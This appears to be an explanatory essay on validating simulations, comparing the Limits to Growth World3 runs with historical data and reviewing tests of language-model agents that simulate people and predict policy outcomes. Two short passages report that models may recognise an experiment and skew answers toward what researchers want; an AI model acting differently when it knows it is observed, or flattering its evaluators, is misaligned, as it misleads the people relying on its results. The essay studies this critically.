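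Wu and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed included some sensitivity analysis, though in nine it was only partial. They also found published results that conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one team found that some models kept cooperating with a partner who betrayed them up to 30 per cent of the time, while another found models that never cooperated again after a betrayal. A council could reach opposite conclusions about how its residents respond to a broken promise, depending on which paper it relied on.

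### Are the problems tractable?

Anthis and colleagues think these difficulties can be overcome. They list five: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They cite studies in which models predicted experimental results well, and note that most researchers have tried only a few of the available improvements. Their suggestions include basing prompts on long interviews with real people, training models further on social-science data, and asking a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a character. They expect the largest gains to come from general progress in AI.

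Later evidence on diversity is mixed. In the two cases Xiao and colleagues tested, further training on role-play narrowed the range of personalities. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a persona made the agents more alike, and that simple personas were better at predicting responses to advertisements and emails. Neither result directly tests what Anthis and colleagues recommend, because the first comes from training on fictional characters rather than survey data, and the second from lists of attributes rather than two-hour interviews.

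Asking the model for an expert prediction avoids the recognition problem, since an expert is supposed to know what the study is about. However, this method no longer simulates a society. The model estimates how many residents would sign the petition without simulating any conversations between neighbours, so the method can't show what those conversations would lead to. Anthis and colleagues also warn that a model that understands what researchers want may skew its answers towards it.

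The audit's most troubling implication is that better models may not fix these problems. If more capable models are more likely to recognize an experiment, they could know more about people but respond less naturally as subjects. The pilot comparison is too rough to settle this. A better test would give older and newer models the same prompts, hide the hypothesis in half the runs, and compare both sets of runs with human results.

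The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues endorse current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. They rank simulated tests of large government policies among the hardest applications and suggest checking parts of such a simulation on real people first. The drone council could do that cheaply by asking a few dozen residents how they would respond to the noise fee, then checking whether the simulated residents give a similar range of answers.

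## How the 1972 runs compare with what happened

Most of the years on World3's graphs were still in the future in 1972, so nobody could check the model as quickly as the drone council, which could compare its simulated residents with real ones in a week. More than fifty of those years have now passed, and several researchers have compared the 1972 curves with historical data.

In the reference run, which continues the trends of 1900 to 1970, world population reaches 6 billion in 2000, close to the real figure of about 6.1 billion. Extrapolating the 1970 growth rate of about 2 per cent a year would have given about 6.7 billion. The run then has population peaking at 7 billion in 2030, but the real population passed 7 billion in 2011 and 8 billion in 2022 and is still growing. Industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015 in the run, but in reality both kept rising after 2015.

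### Thirty years of data

Turner (2008), then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, made the first systematic comparison he knew of in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. He compared the eight variables plotted in the 1972 book with data from 1970 to 2000, using three of the book's runs: the standard run, a "comprehensive technology" run that combines the book's technical remedies, and a "stabilized world" run that also limits growth itself. He left out earlier years because the builders had tuned the model to them. He scaled most of the data to match the model in 1970, so the comparison mostly tests changes since then.

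His main measure of fit, which the later studies also use, is the normalised root mean square deviation:

$$\text{NRMSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (m_t - d_t)^2}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t d_t}$$

Here *m* is the model's value, *d* is the measured value and *N* is the number of dates compared. Zero is a perfect match, and 0.2 means the typical gap is a fifth of the average measured value. He also compared the level and slope of each curve in 2000. The table gives some of the gaps in level.

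| Gap between run and data in 2000 | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run scored below 0.2 on every variable except the death rate. Turner concluded that the world was following this run, which ends in collapse, and he reached the same conclusion with updated data in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014).

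The perfect score for population is less impressive than it looks, because the standard run overstates both birth and death rates and the errors cancel. The world had more than twice as many births as deaths in 2000, so a 15 per cent error in births is about as many people as a 40 per cent error in deaths. Together the two errors left the population total accurate, although Turner argues that World3's sectors are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one would spread and spoil the match in others.

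Turner's pollution score depends on how he measured pollution. World3's pollution is a composite of long-lasting pollutants that nobody measures, so he used carbon dioxide in the air and subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the level of 1900, because the model starts that year with no global pollution. The excess over 300 grew 2.7 times between 1970 and 2000, compared with a little over three times in the run. The concentration itself rose by only about 13 per cent. The subtraction is defensible, but the data would not match the run without it.

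For resources, he favoured the critics by treating metals and minerals as unlimited and counting only fuels. He estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the original stock remained in 2000, compared with about 70 per cent in the standard run. Extraction was still cheap, as it had been before 1970, so the data could not test the rising costs that cause the collapse in the model.

The other two runs fit badly because they assume sweeping changes from 1975 that the world didn't make. The mismatch therefore doesn't show whether those changes would have worked. Turner says he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

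### Four runs that lie close together

Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3. She published the work the following year as Gaya Herrington, in a journal article with the same title. The model's builders had last retuned it to data from around 1990, so the later years were a fairer test. She compared ten variables, including human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint, with data that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. She also added a run with twice the resources to Turner's three types of run.

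She counted a run as a good fit for a variable if its level was within 20 per cent of the data, its recent rate of change was within 50 per cent, and its NRMSD was no higher than 0.2. She then counted the variables for which each run came closest, allowing ties. The comprehensive technology run came closest for seven variables, the doubled-resource run for six, the standard run for four and the stabilized run for three. Two variables had no run that qualified as a good fit. She had expected the standard run to come closest most often.

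The ranking means little because the four runs had barely diverged. Below are some of the gaps she found between model and data, and what happens later in each run.

| Run | Population | Food per person | Human welfare | Later in the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −6% | −13% | −3% | Collapse as resources run down |
| Doubled resources | −5% | −12% | −1% | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | −5% | −11% | 0% | Moderate decline |
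| Stabilized world | −11% | −8% | 0% | No decline |

On welfare, the run that collapses first and the run that never collapses are three percentage points apart, well within Branderhorst's tolerance of twenty. She says a few more years of data could reverse their order. Writing under her own name, Herrington, in a later post for Earth4All, a successor project to *The Limits to Growth*, she repeated that the data aligned with the runs "for now", since the runs diverge significantly only after 2020.

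Her rates of change include a result less favorable to the model. At the end of her comparison, food per person was already falling in all four runs, while the measured supply was still rising. The measured series stopped in 2013, and a slope calculated over five years is not very reliable. But food per person is one of the few variables that had already reached a turning point in the runs, and the measured data showed no such turn.

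She also retested the original 1972 runs. In Turner's last comparison, the standard run had come closest on six variables and comprehensive technology on three. With her newer data, the standard run came closest on three and comprehensive technology on four. By then the standard run's figure for remaining resources was also much too low, 27 to 45 per cent below the various estimates she used.

The simple economy from the earlier sections shows why better data wouldn't have settled the matter. In its first 50 years, usable output grows to 4.1 times its starting level. It would grow by the same amount if the mines held twice as much or could never run out, because extraction costs stay flat until half the stock is gone. Even perfect records of those 50 years couldn't distinguish the three cases, but by year 70 output has fallen to 2.5 times its starting level in the original economy and risen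 to 7.3 times in the other two.

The 1972 World3 runs diverge only a little during the growth phase, so a match with real data from that phase mainly shows that the builders modeled growth correctly. This was worth checking, since a model that missed even the growth would deserve no further attention. But the match gives almost no support to the projected collapse that made *The Limits to Growth* famous.

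### What refitting does

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, instead looked for the parameter values that would make World3 best match the record. They let 35 parameters vary and compared the model with eight data series, mostly covering the last 50 years. A program tried up to 60 values for one parameter, kept the best, and moved on to the next, repeating the cycle until the total error stopped falling. More reliable series, such as population, counted more toward that total.

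The total error fell 18 per cent, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272 for the refitted run. The fit improved a good deal for industrial output and pollution, but it got slightly worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. The refitted run still ends in overshoot and collapse through resource depletion, and Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030. Like the 1972 team, they consider the model valid only while the curves are rising.

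Some of the new values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm grew from 20 years to more than 110, which helps explain why pollution now peaks about 50 years later. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The optimiser adjusts parameters to reduce the error, whether or not the resulting values are realistic. Such values suggest that the parameters were compensating for faults elsewhere in the model or in the proxy data.

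The estimated stock of resources, which determines when the modelled collapse comes, also depended on where the search began. When the program started from the original stock, it settled slightly below it. When it started from twice that amount, it settled 30 per cent above the original, with nearly the same total error. Fifty years of data were therefore not enough to determine the stock. The two studies also rank the older runs differently. Nebel and colleagues found the standard run slightly closer to the data than the doubled-resource run, while Branderhorst found the reverse. They compared yearly growth rates for five of their series, whereas she mostly compared levels.

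Refitting is a normal part of modelling, because a model with old parameters is a poor guide, but it changes what the match is evidence for. The 1972 reference run could have been wrong about the population of 2000, which nobody knew then, but the refitted model could hardly be, because the modellers knew that figure when they chose the parameters. Fitting the model to the data up to 2000 and scoring it on the next twenty years would have been a proper backtest. Since they used all the years for fitting, only later events can test the result.

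In the newsletter guest post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) reports an amateur check of the refitted model. He reran it and got a collapse in industrial output by 2025 at the latest, but world motor vehicle production had not slumped. He blamed the pandemic for distorting the data behind the refit, and raised the resource stock by about a fifth so that the model's industrial curve matched vehicle production. This moved the peak in industrial output to roughly the present.

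This is weak evidence about the world economy, because vehicles are a single industry, subsidies affect electric car sales, and Warm worked alone. But it clearly shows how a forecast can be kept after it misses. Warm also tried three values for the resource stock and admits that vehicle production up to 2025 is compatible with all of them. Any of the three could turn out to be the best, depending on what carmakers do between 2026 and 2028. Each refit is reasonable on its own, but after several, the predicted collapse is always a few years away, so someone needs to keep a record of the earlier dates.

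Other recent work with World3 doesn't compare the model with the historical record. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) adds the growth of AI data centres to the model as a source of pollution, and calls the model viable for studying AI's impact because the expected changes appear in its output. Adding a source of pollution to the equations should increase the pollution they produce, so this result checks the programming but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the real effect.

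### Patterns instead of dates

Defenders of World3 reply that judging the model by its dates misses the point. The builders claimed that growth in a finite system with delays tends to overshoot and collapse, and said their graphs showed only tendencies of behaviour. On this view, a peak in 2045 would vindicate the model as well as one in 2015. The defenders have some evidence that changing the model's parameters affects when collapse happens more than whether it happens. Vermeulen and de Jongh had averted the population collapse with small parameter changes. Branderhorst reports that Turner later repeated those changes and still found overshoot and collapse, which the changes had presumably postponed.

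The reply is a fair account of what the 1972 team intended. But if the claim concerns only the pattern, a good match in the year 2000 can't support it much either, because every pattern under discussion shows steady growth up to 2000. Defenders can't count matches in particular years as evidence while dismissing the misses.

A claim about a pattern can still be shown to be wrong. Meadows and colleagues wrote that, without major change, growth would stop within a century, so they were mistaken if population and industry are both still growing in 2072 and the system is recognisably the same. No government can wait that long, but evidence could show sooner that the mechanisms behind the pattern are wrong.

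One is the cost of extraction. In World3, the share of industrial capital used to obtain resources stays at 5 per cent until about half the stock is gone, and reaches 60 per cent when a quarter is left. If real economies pass the halfway mark and the share barely rises, they lack what causes the resource collapse in the model. The halfway mark is hard to locate, though. Turner's high estimate of the original fuel stock is two and a half times his low one, and Warm thinks the world has already used about half of its fossil fuels. Turner later looked at the energy producers get back for each unit they spend extracting oil, which has been falling steadily. This fits the model, but oil is only one fuel, and the mechanism fails if cheaper sources replace it.

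The critics' reruns avoided collapse when cleaner technology improved faster than the economy grew, so a lasting fall in total pollution alongside rising output would be evidence against the model's builders. But the long record supports the builders. Turner points out that carbon emissions per unit of economic output had fallen for well over a century while total emissions kept growing.

Population may be the most revealing case, because it could peak for a different reason than the model gives. In the reference run, growth ends when food and health care fail and the death rate climbs. Turner extrapolated the trends of the 1990s and found that births and deaths would meet around 2030, give or take a decade, at a higher population than in the run and with birth rates still falling. Nebel and colleagues took the rise in the world's death rate in 2020, the first since 1964, as one sign that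 the turn had come, although they also say the model can't reproduce short shocks such as the pandemic. Life expectancy would be a better measure, since the death rate also rises when a healthy population grows old. If population peaks while people are living longer than ever, the curve may look much like the one from 1972 even though the model's explanation was wrong.

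## How language-model simulations score against known outcomes

A language model that simulates 2024 may have been trained on text about 2024. This makes language-model simulations harder to test against the past than the 1972 runs of World3 were, and many researchers have settled for judging whether the results look right.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that simulated social life with language-model agents. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective judgments of plausibility, including 15 that relied on nothing else. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate the plausibility of its own output, even though models tend to favour text they wrote. The larger PIMMUR audit likewise found that only about a third of studies compared their results with data on people.

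Larooij and Törnberg add that studies that use real data often check the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, it is useful to check whether the agents share and follow as people do, but it hardly matters whether their posts read like human posts.

Most of the 35 studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg price a run with 100 agents, ten interactions per step and 100 steps at $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025, or $100 on a better one. Running every combination of ten values for each of two settings ten times takes a thousand runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000.

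### Copies of people

The most direct check is to ask a person and a simulated copy of that person the same questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), whose subtitle refers to five key distortions, did this in 19 studies whose plans the researchers registered in advance. It measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the width of the answer scale. A poor copy can score well on this measure. Suppose a third of the drone town rates the delivery service 3 out of 5, a third 4 and a third 5. If every copy answers 4, the average error is two thirds of a point on a scale four points wide, so accuracy is 83 per cent, although the copies' answers don't distinguish enthusiasts from sceptics. The study therefore also measured the correlation between each person's answers and the copy's. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports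 that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they copy.

A council often doesn't need a simulation that reproduces current opinion, because it wants to know how a policy would change opinion. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues from experiments with climate messages that these are separate skills. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a flight limit from 60 to 62 per cent. A simulation that estimates 61 per cent both with and without the leaflet is only one point off each time, but it misses the leaflet's effect. Estimates of 40 and 42 per cent would each be 20 points too low but would get the effect exactly right.

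### Predicting experiments

Language models have done better at predicting effects. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), by a team led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and each experiment's messages and questions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match.

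A correlation ignores scale, however, so it would stay the same if every prediction were doubled. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but estimated effects around twice as big as the real ones. If a simulated noise fee cut flights by 30 per cent when the real fee would cut them by 15, the council might correctly prefer the fee to a weaker option and still set it far too low. Bickley also notes that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that its forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone.

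The correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, which test many interventions against one another, but were comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

Models are also less reliable on effects that differ between groups. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues re-ran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, meaning effects that depend on some other factor. Most questions about who gains and who loses from a policy are about interactions, such as whether a noise fee hurts small delivery firms more than large ones. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 published field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West.

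In all these tests, the simulated people don't talk to each other. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates discussion as well, using three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. One asks people to choose a response to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives lost or lives saved. Another asks whether a harmful military event was deliberate, and the third presents the same proposal as coming from different sources. In the original experiments, people decided alone, in chatrooms of equals, or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents profiles taken from survey respondents and put them in the same three arrangements.

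The agents reproduced the human result in all three individual experiments and the direction of the effect in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about one time in nine. In the original experiments, discussion had not significantly reduced the human participants' biases, so agents who ignored one another might have scored about as well on the group comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend only that researchers use such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

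Models predict people's answers better when they are trained on more human data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small open model further on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before the extra training, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's did. The gain was 71 per cent when the training included some conditions of a study and the test used the others. For the drone council, this suggests asking real residents about two or three versions of the fee and using a model to predict their answers to the other versions.

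Elections are a stricter test because the result arrives on a known date and can't be in a model's training data beforehand. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the startup Aaru, which replaces poll respondents with AI agents, showed Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Donald Trump won. Conventional polls also showed a near tie, so this one miss doesn't show that agents are worse than polls, and it gives no reason to think they are better.

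### Answers in the training text

A language model tested on a published experiment may reproduce the result from its training data instead of predicting it. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which researchers hid answer options from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 reproduced them word for word 57 per cent of the time. Larooij and Törnberg consider this danger serious for studies that check a simulation against a well-known social pattern. A simulated network, for example, may develop echo chambers because the model was trained on what sociologists have written about them.

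The usual way to guard against a model having seen the results in training is to use only results that came out after its training ended. Ashokkumar's team did this for part of its archive and found that the correlations stayed high. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did it for the whole test. She gathered plans that economists had registered before running their studies, used one language model to turn them into numerical questions and another to check the questions, and matched these to results that first appeared in 2026. The forecasting models had no web access, and each was tested only on papers released after its own cutoff date.

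The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 100. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra also did better than the older GPT-5.1 on the same papers. Across the models, the 80 per cent confidence ranges contained the true result about 80 per cent of the time.

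Astra was this accurate partly because most interventions have little effect. Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Vivalt also had to discard most of her questions, because the papers often reported no result that matched the plan. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can predict the effects of real programmes whose results it has not read, although Vivalt asked the model for a number directly and did not simulate people.

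### PolicyCast

Le and colleagues ran a similar test on AI policy. Their dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, along with 711 published expert analyses. A model receives evidence dated before each decision, such as the policy's provisions and earlier events, and predicts whether the policy passed, which kinds of organisation it affected, and whether it helped or harmed each.

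Official records show whether a bill passed but not who gained from it. For 34 roles, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extract the answers from expert analyses. For named companies, a human annotator researched each case. Two annotators labelled the same 90 cases and agreed on 72 per cent of them, and on 95 per cent of the cases where both saw a clear benefit or harm.

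The scores need a little explanation:

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of two shares, the adopted bills that a method gets right and the failed bills that it gets right, so always guessing failure scores 0.5.
- **F1** combines the share of flagged organisations that the policy really affected with the share of affected organisations that the model flagged, and is low if either share is low.
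- **Macro-F1** calculates F1 separately for "benefit" and "harm" and averages the two.

Always giving the more common answer is right about 64 per cent of the time for the 34 roles, but its macro-F1 is only 0.39 because it never identifies the less common cases.

The main experiment compared a single prompt covering every role with separate agents that each play one role. The table shows macro-F1 for benefit or harm on 153 policies from 2024 onwards.

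| Method | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all roles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate role-played agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| The same agents after reading one another's answers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The single prompt did better by 0.07 to 0.12 with every model and was also better at identifying who was affected. Le and colleagues think that having all the parties in one prompt gives the model useful points of comparison.

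But the two methods also differ in that the single prompt is a request for a neutral analyst's view, while each agent is told to reason only from its own interests. Since the labels come from analysts' articles, the neutral prompt starts closer to them. A simulated chipmaker that calls a mild rule harmful loses points, even if real chipmakers would say the same to Congress. The result is good evidence against using role-played agents to predict a policy's effects as analysts see them, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents resemble the organisations they play.

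Longer discussion didn't reliably improve scores either. In a test on 20 policies with Qwen2.5-72B, agents exchanged messages for 20 rounds. Private messages between chosen partners lowered macro-F1 by 0.09, and showing every agent all the current answers lowered it by 0.04. Formal debate left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4 per cent of their answers. In three simulated deliberations on the 2022 US chip export controls, agents sometimes wrote that they had changed their views, but their recorded positions never changed.

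Le and colleagues then tested whether the agents persuade one another. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a partner's proposal, reset the agent to the same starting point, and varied what it saw. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8 per cent of cases when it saw no proposal, 35.5 per cent when it saw the partner's full argument, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt only listed the action as an option. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable. The test used only one model, DeepSeek-V3, and only proposals that agents had already accepted once. But it suggests that simulated negotiations may not show which arguments work, because an agent may agree only because somebody mentioned the option.

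Instructions also affected who cooperated. In the export-control scenario, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese parties. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. In another case, NVIDIA and Microsoft agents each proposed a partnership with the other to supply a US research programme. The real companies both contributed, but through separate commitments to a federal scheme, so the simulation had the right participants but the wrong relationship between them.

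Adding 16 labelled examples of earlier policies helped most, improving eight of nine combinations of model and method. Richer descriptions of what each party wants and fears sometimes lowered scores, as when DeepSeek-V3's separate agents fell from 0.61 to 0.45. On a coarser set of 12 categories, a small model given further training, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted best, with a macro-F1 of 0.85. The best of the much larger models, which were only prompted, scored 0.67. The true gap may be smaller, because six policy titles, such as those of reintroduced bills, appear in both the training and the test data, and a program generated some of the labels.

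### Will the bill pass?

Where a bill was introduced largely predicted whether it passed. Le and colleagues had 99 bills with known outcomes, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80 for balanced accuracy. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress, where most AI bills fail, scored 0.86. Giving the model earlier events as well raised its score to 0.89.

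With so few bills, these gaps are small. Each adopted bill counts for 0.013 of the score and each failed bill for 0.008, so the rule's lead over the text-only model equals about five adopted bills or seven failed ones. The 0.03 lead for the model with earlier events equals two to four bills. Some of those events come from analyses published after the bill's date, so that model may have had information about what happened next.

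A group of agents that discussed each bill did best, at 0.96. But it used models whose training ended after 64 per cent of the bills, so Le and colleagues don't treat the passage scores as a fully controlled forecasting test. They also checked for leakage by asking models six questions about events since 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a telltale term in all six answers, as expected of a recent model. GPT-3.5 was the only one of the three main models whose stated cutoff, September 2021, fell clearly before the test period, yet it used a telltale term in four answers, and in five on a repeat run.

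The models are also several generations old. Vivalt's results suggest that current ones would score higher, but their training data would also include more of the outcomes. A clean test of a current model would have to use policies that governments decide on after its training ends.

### The policy nobody tried

Even a backtest with clean dates has no directly observed policy effects to score against. Of the 1,233 policies whose status Le and colleagues audited, 428 were in force and 792 were pending. A pending bill has had no effects yet, so labeling it harmful to chipmakers records an analyst's expectation. Once a law is in force, people can see what followed it, but not what would have happened without it or under the alternative that the legislature rejected.

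Luo and colleagues argue that this rules out the usual way to validate a predictive model, which is to hide some known answers and count how many it gets right. They also think that existing workarounds for partly missing answers don't carry over. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it can look at similar applicants whom a more lenient loan officer approved. No similar comparison is possible for the 2022 US export controls, because we can't observe a United States that didn't impose them. For marginalised groups, they add, even the known answers may mislead, because past discrimination shaped the behaviour in the historical record. A simulation could match that record closely and still be wrong about how people would respond to fairer treatment.

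Randomised experiments avoid the problem by keeping a control group, and 37 of the 39 papers from which Vivalt drew her questions used some form of randomisation. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared outcomes with and without the policy. Language models have therefore scored best on questions where researchers could observe what happened without the intervention. Rules for frontier AI usually apply to a whole country at once, and to only a few companies. Researchers can make some comparisons between US states or between countries, and they can run experiments on parts of a rule, such as the wording of a warning label. Neither method shows what happens when every major developer has to comply at the same time.

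There are also few past cases to learn from. Le and colleagues scanned 82,967 bills from six US Congresses and found 558 about AI, of which 14 became law. Always predicting failure would be right for 97.5 per cent of the AI bills but useless to anyone drafting a new one. Labelled precedents were among the most reliable aids in PolicyCast, but a new kind of rule has no precedents.

The 792 pending policies offer one better test. Researchers could ask current models about all of them now, store the answers, and score those answers as governments decide. Because no model could have read the outcomes, this would fairly test predictions of which policies pass and, some years later, of how companies respond to the new laws. Policies that fail would still have no effects to score.

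## How scenarios came to be read as predictions

Readers of *The Limits to Growth* never agreed on what its model predicted, which they needed to do before they could judge its accuracy. In 1989 Ronald Bailey, the science editor of *Forbes*, wrote that according to the book the world would run out of gold by 1981, tin by 1987, petroleum by 1992 and copper by 1993. None of this happened, and many people came to know the book mainly for being wrong. Bailey's dates came from a table in an early chapter, but the book's model, World3, did not use that table and has no variables for gold, tin, petroleum or copper.

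### A table of mineral reserves

Meadows and colleagues included the table to show how quickly a growing economy uses up a fixed stock. For 19 minerals and fuels, they divided known reserves by annual use to get *s*, the number of years the reserves would last at constant use. Known chromium reserves were 775 million tons and the world mined 1.85 million tons a year, so *s* was 419 years.

But chromium use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. If use starts at *C* tons a year and grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *t* years is *C*(*e*<sup>*rt*</sup> − 1)/*r*. The reserves run out when this total equals *sC*, which happens after

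$$t = \frac{\ln(rs + 1)}{r}$$

years. For chromium, *rs* + 1 is 11.9, its natural logarithm is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. The last column of the table below shows the dates Bailey printed.

| Resource | Growth in use per year | Years left at constant use | Years left at growing use | The same, with five times the reserves | Bailey's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
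| Tin | 1.1% | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 2.9% | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 | none |

The table was meant to show how growing use shortens the time that reserves last. Five times as much petroleum would last 155 years if use stayed constant, but only 50 if use kept growing, because each doubling of the reserves would then add only about 18 years.

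Every figure in the growing-use columns holds only if use keeps growing at the same rate and nobody finds more than the column allows for. Known reserves are the deposits that companies have located and can extract at a profit. Neither condition held for petroleum. Use grew much more slowly after the price rises of the 1970s, and companies kept finding oil. By 2000 the world had burned more than the 455 billion barrels in the table and still had plenty left.

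Meadows and colleagues warned that real availability would depend on factors too complicated for either index. Their separate model of chromium included ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes. In that model, chromium stays cheap for decades and then quickly becomes expensive. After 125 years about 5 per cent of it remains, but it costs more than anyone will pay. The chapter concludes that most of the important minerals would be extremely costly in a hundred years, not that copper would run out by 1993.

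World3 instead has one general resource, with enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Even by the table's crude formula, with use growing at 4 per cent a year, that stock lasts 60 years, until about 2030.

### How the dates spread

The confusion began within weeks of publication. On 2 April 1972 the *New York Times* printed a review by three American academics, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, who called the book "an empty and misleading work". They described the standard run as a future in which silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials are gone within 40 years and income per person starts to fall around 2020. The fall in income comes from the run, but the named metals can only have come from the table. The reviewers also wrote that all the simulations "invariably end in collapse", although the stabilised runs do not.

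Much of the review is a fair argument about technology, and the reviewers did place the decline in the twenty-first century. They also worried about how the public would read the book. They thought that if people believed pollution control was pointless without an end to growth, power companies would have an excuse to go on polluting. Ross later said that the book was a bold attempt with very negative consequences (interview in Oltmans, *On Growth*, 1974).

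The oil crisis then tied the book to petroleum. Prices quadrupled between October 1973 and March 1974, and a *Newsweek* cover showed Uncle Sam looking into an empty horn of plenty under the headline "Running out of everything". This seemed to confirm the book, although prices rose because exporting countries cut supplies, not because oil was running out. Bardi (2011), in *Cassandra’s curse*, argues that the crisis later did the book great harm. People had mistaken it for the predicted catastrophe, so when oil became cheap again in the 1980s, they concluded that the prediction had failed. This account is plausible, but Bardi offers no survey or count of press coverage to support it.

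Bailey's article came at that point. He kept one of the table's conditions, writing that the minerals would run out "at 1972 rates of growth", but dropped the other, that nobody would find any more. He also ignored the neighbouring column, which assumed five times the reserves and would have moved his date for petroleum to 2022. A few years later the Harvard economist Robert Stavins left out both conditions when he wrote in an economics journal that, by the book's estimates, gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already be exhausted.

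Later accounts also moved the catastrophe to an earlier date. Donella Meadows collected examples for a 1995 column. In 1992 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, had written that, according to the original study, modern society would perish by the 1980s if business went on as usual. This kept the study's condition but put the collapse several decades earlier. A Reuters report from the same year faulted the book because China and India had not starved. In France, according to a review of the book on Jean-Marc Jancovici's website, people often say the Club of Rome predicted that oil would run out in 2000.

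The error persisted because journalists kept repeating it. Meadows had met one of them, Gregg Easterbrook, at a conference and asked him how to stop it. He told her that reporters looked things up in a shared database of past articles, that each repetition added another entry, and that all she could do was wait for the next one and publish a correction. He then repeated the claim in the preface of a 1995 book, and she corrected it in her column.

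Bardi's rebuttal is right on the main point, that the numbers in the table were not forecasts of the world's future. None of the book's runs collapses before the twenty-first century. He gets some details wrong. He says Bailey took his dates from the second column, which lists the reserves themselves, but Bailey's dates are 1972 plus the figures for growing use, except for natural gas, which is a year out. Bardi also says Stavins copied *Forbes*, but Stavins's list includes silver, which is missing from the passage Bardi quotes. Bardi wonders whether industry organised the attacks, as chemical companies had organised against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but admits he has no evidence.

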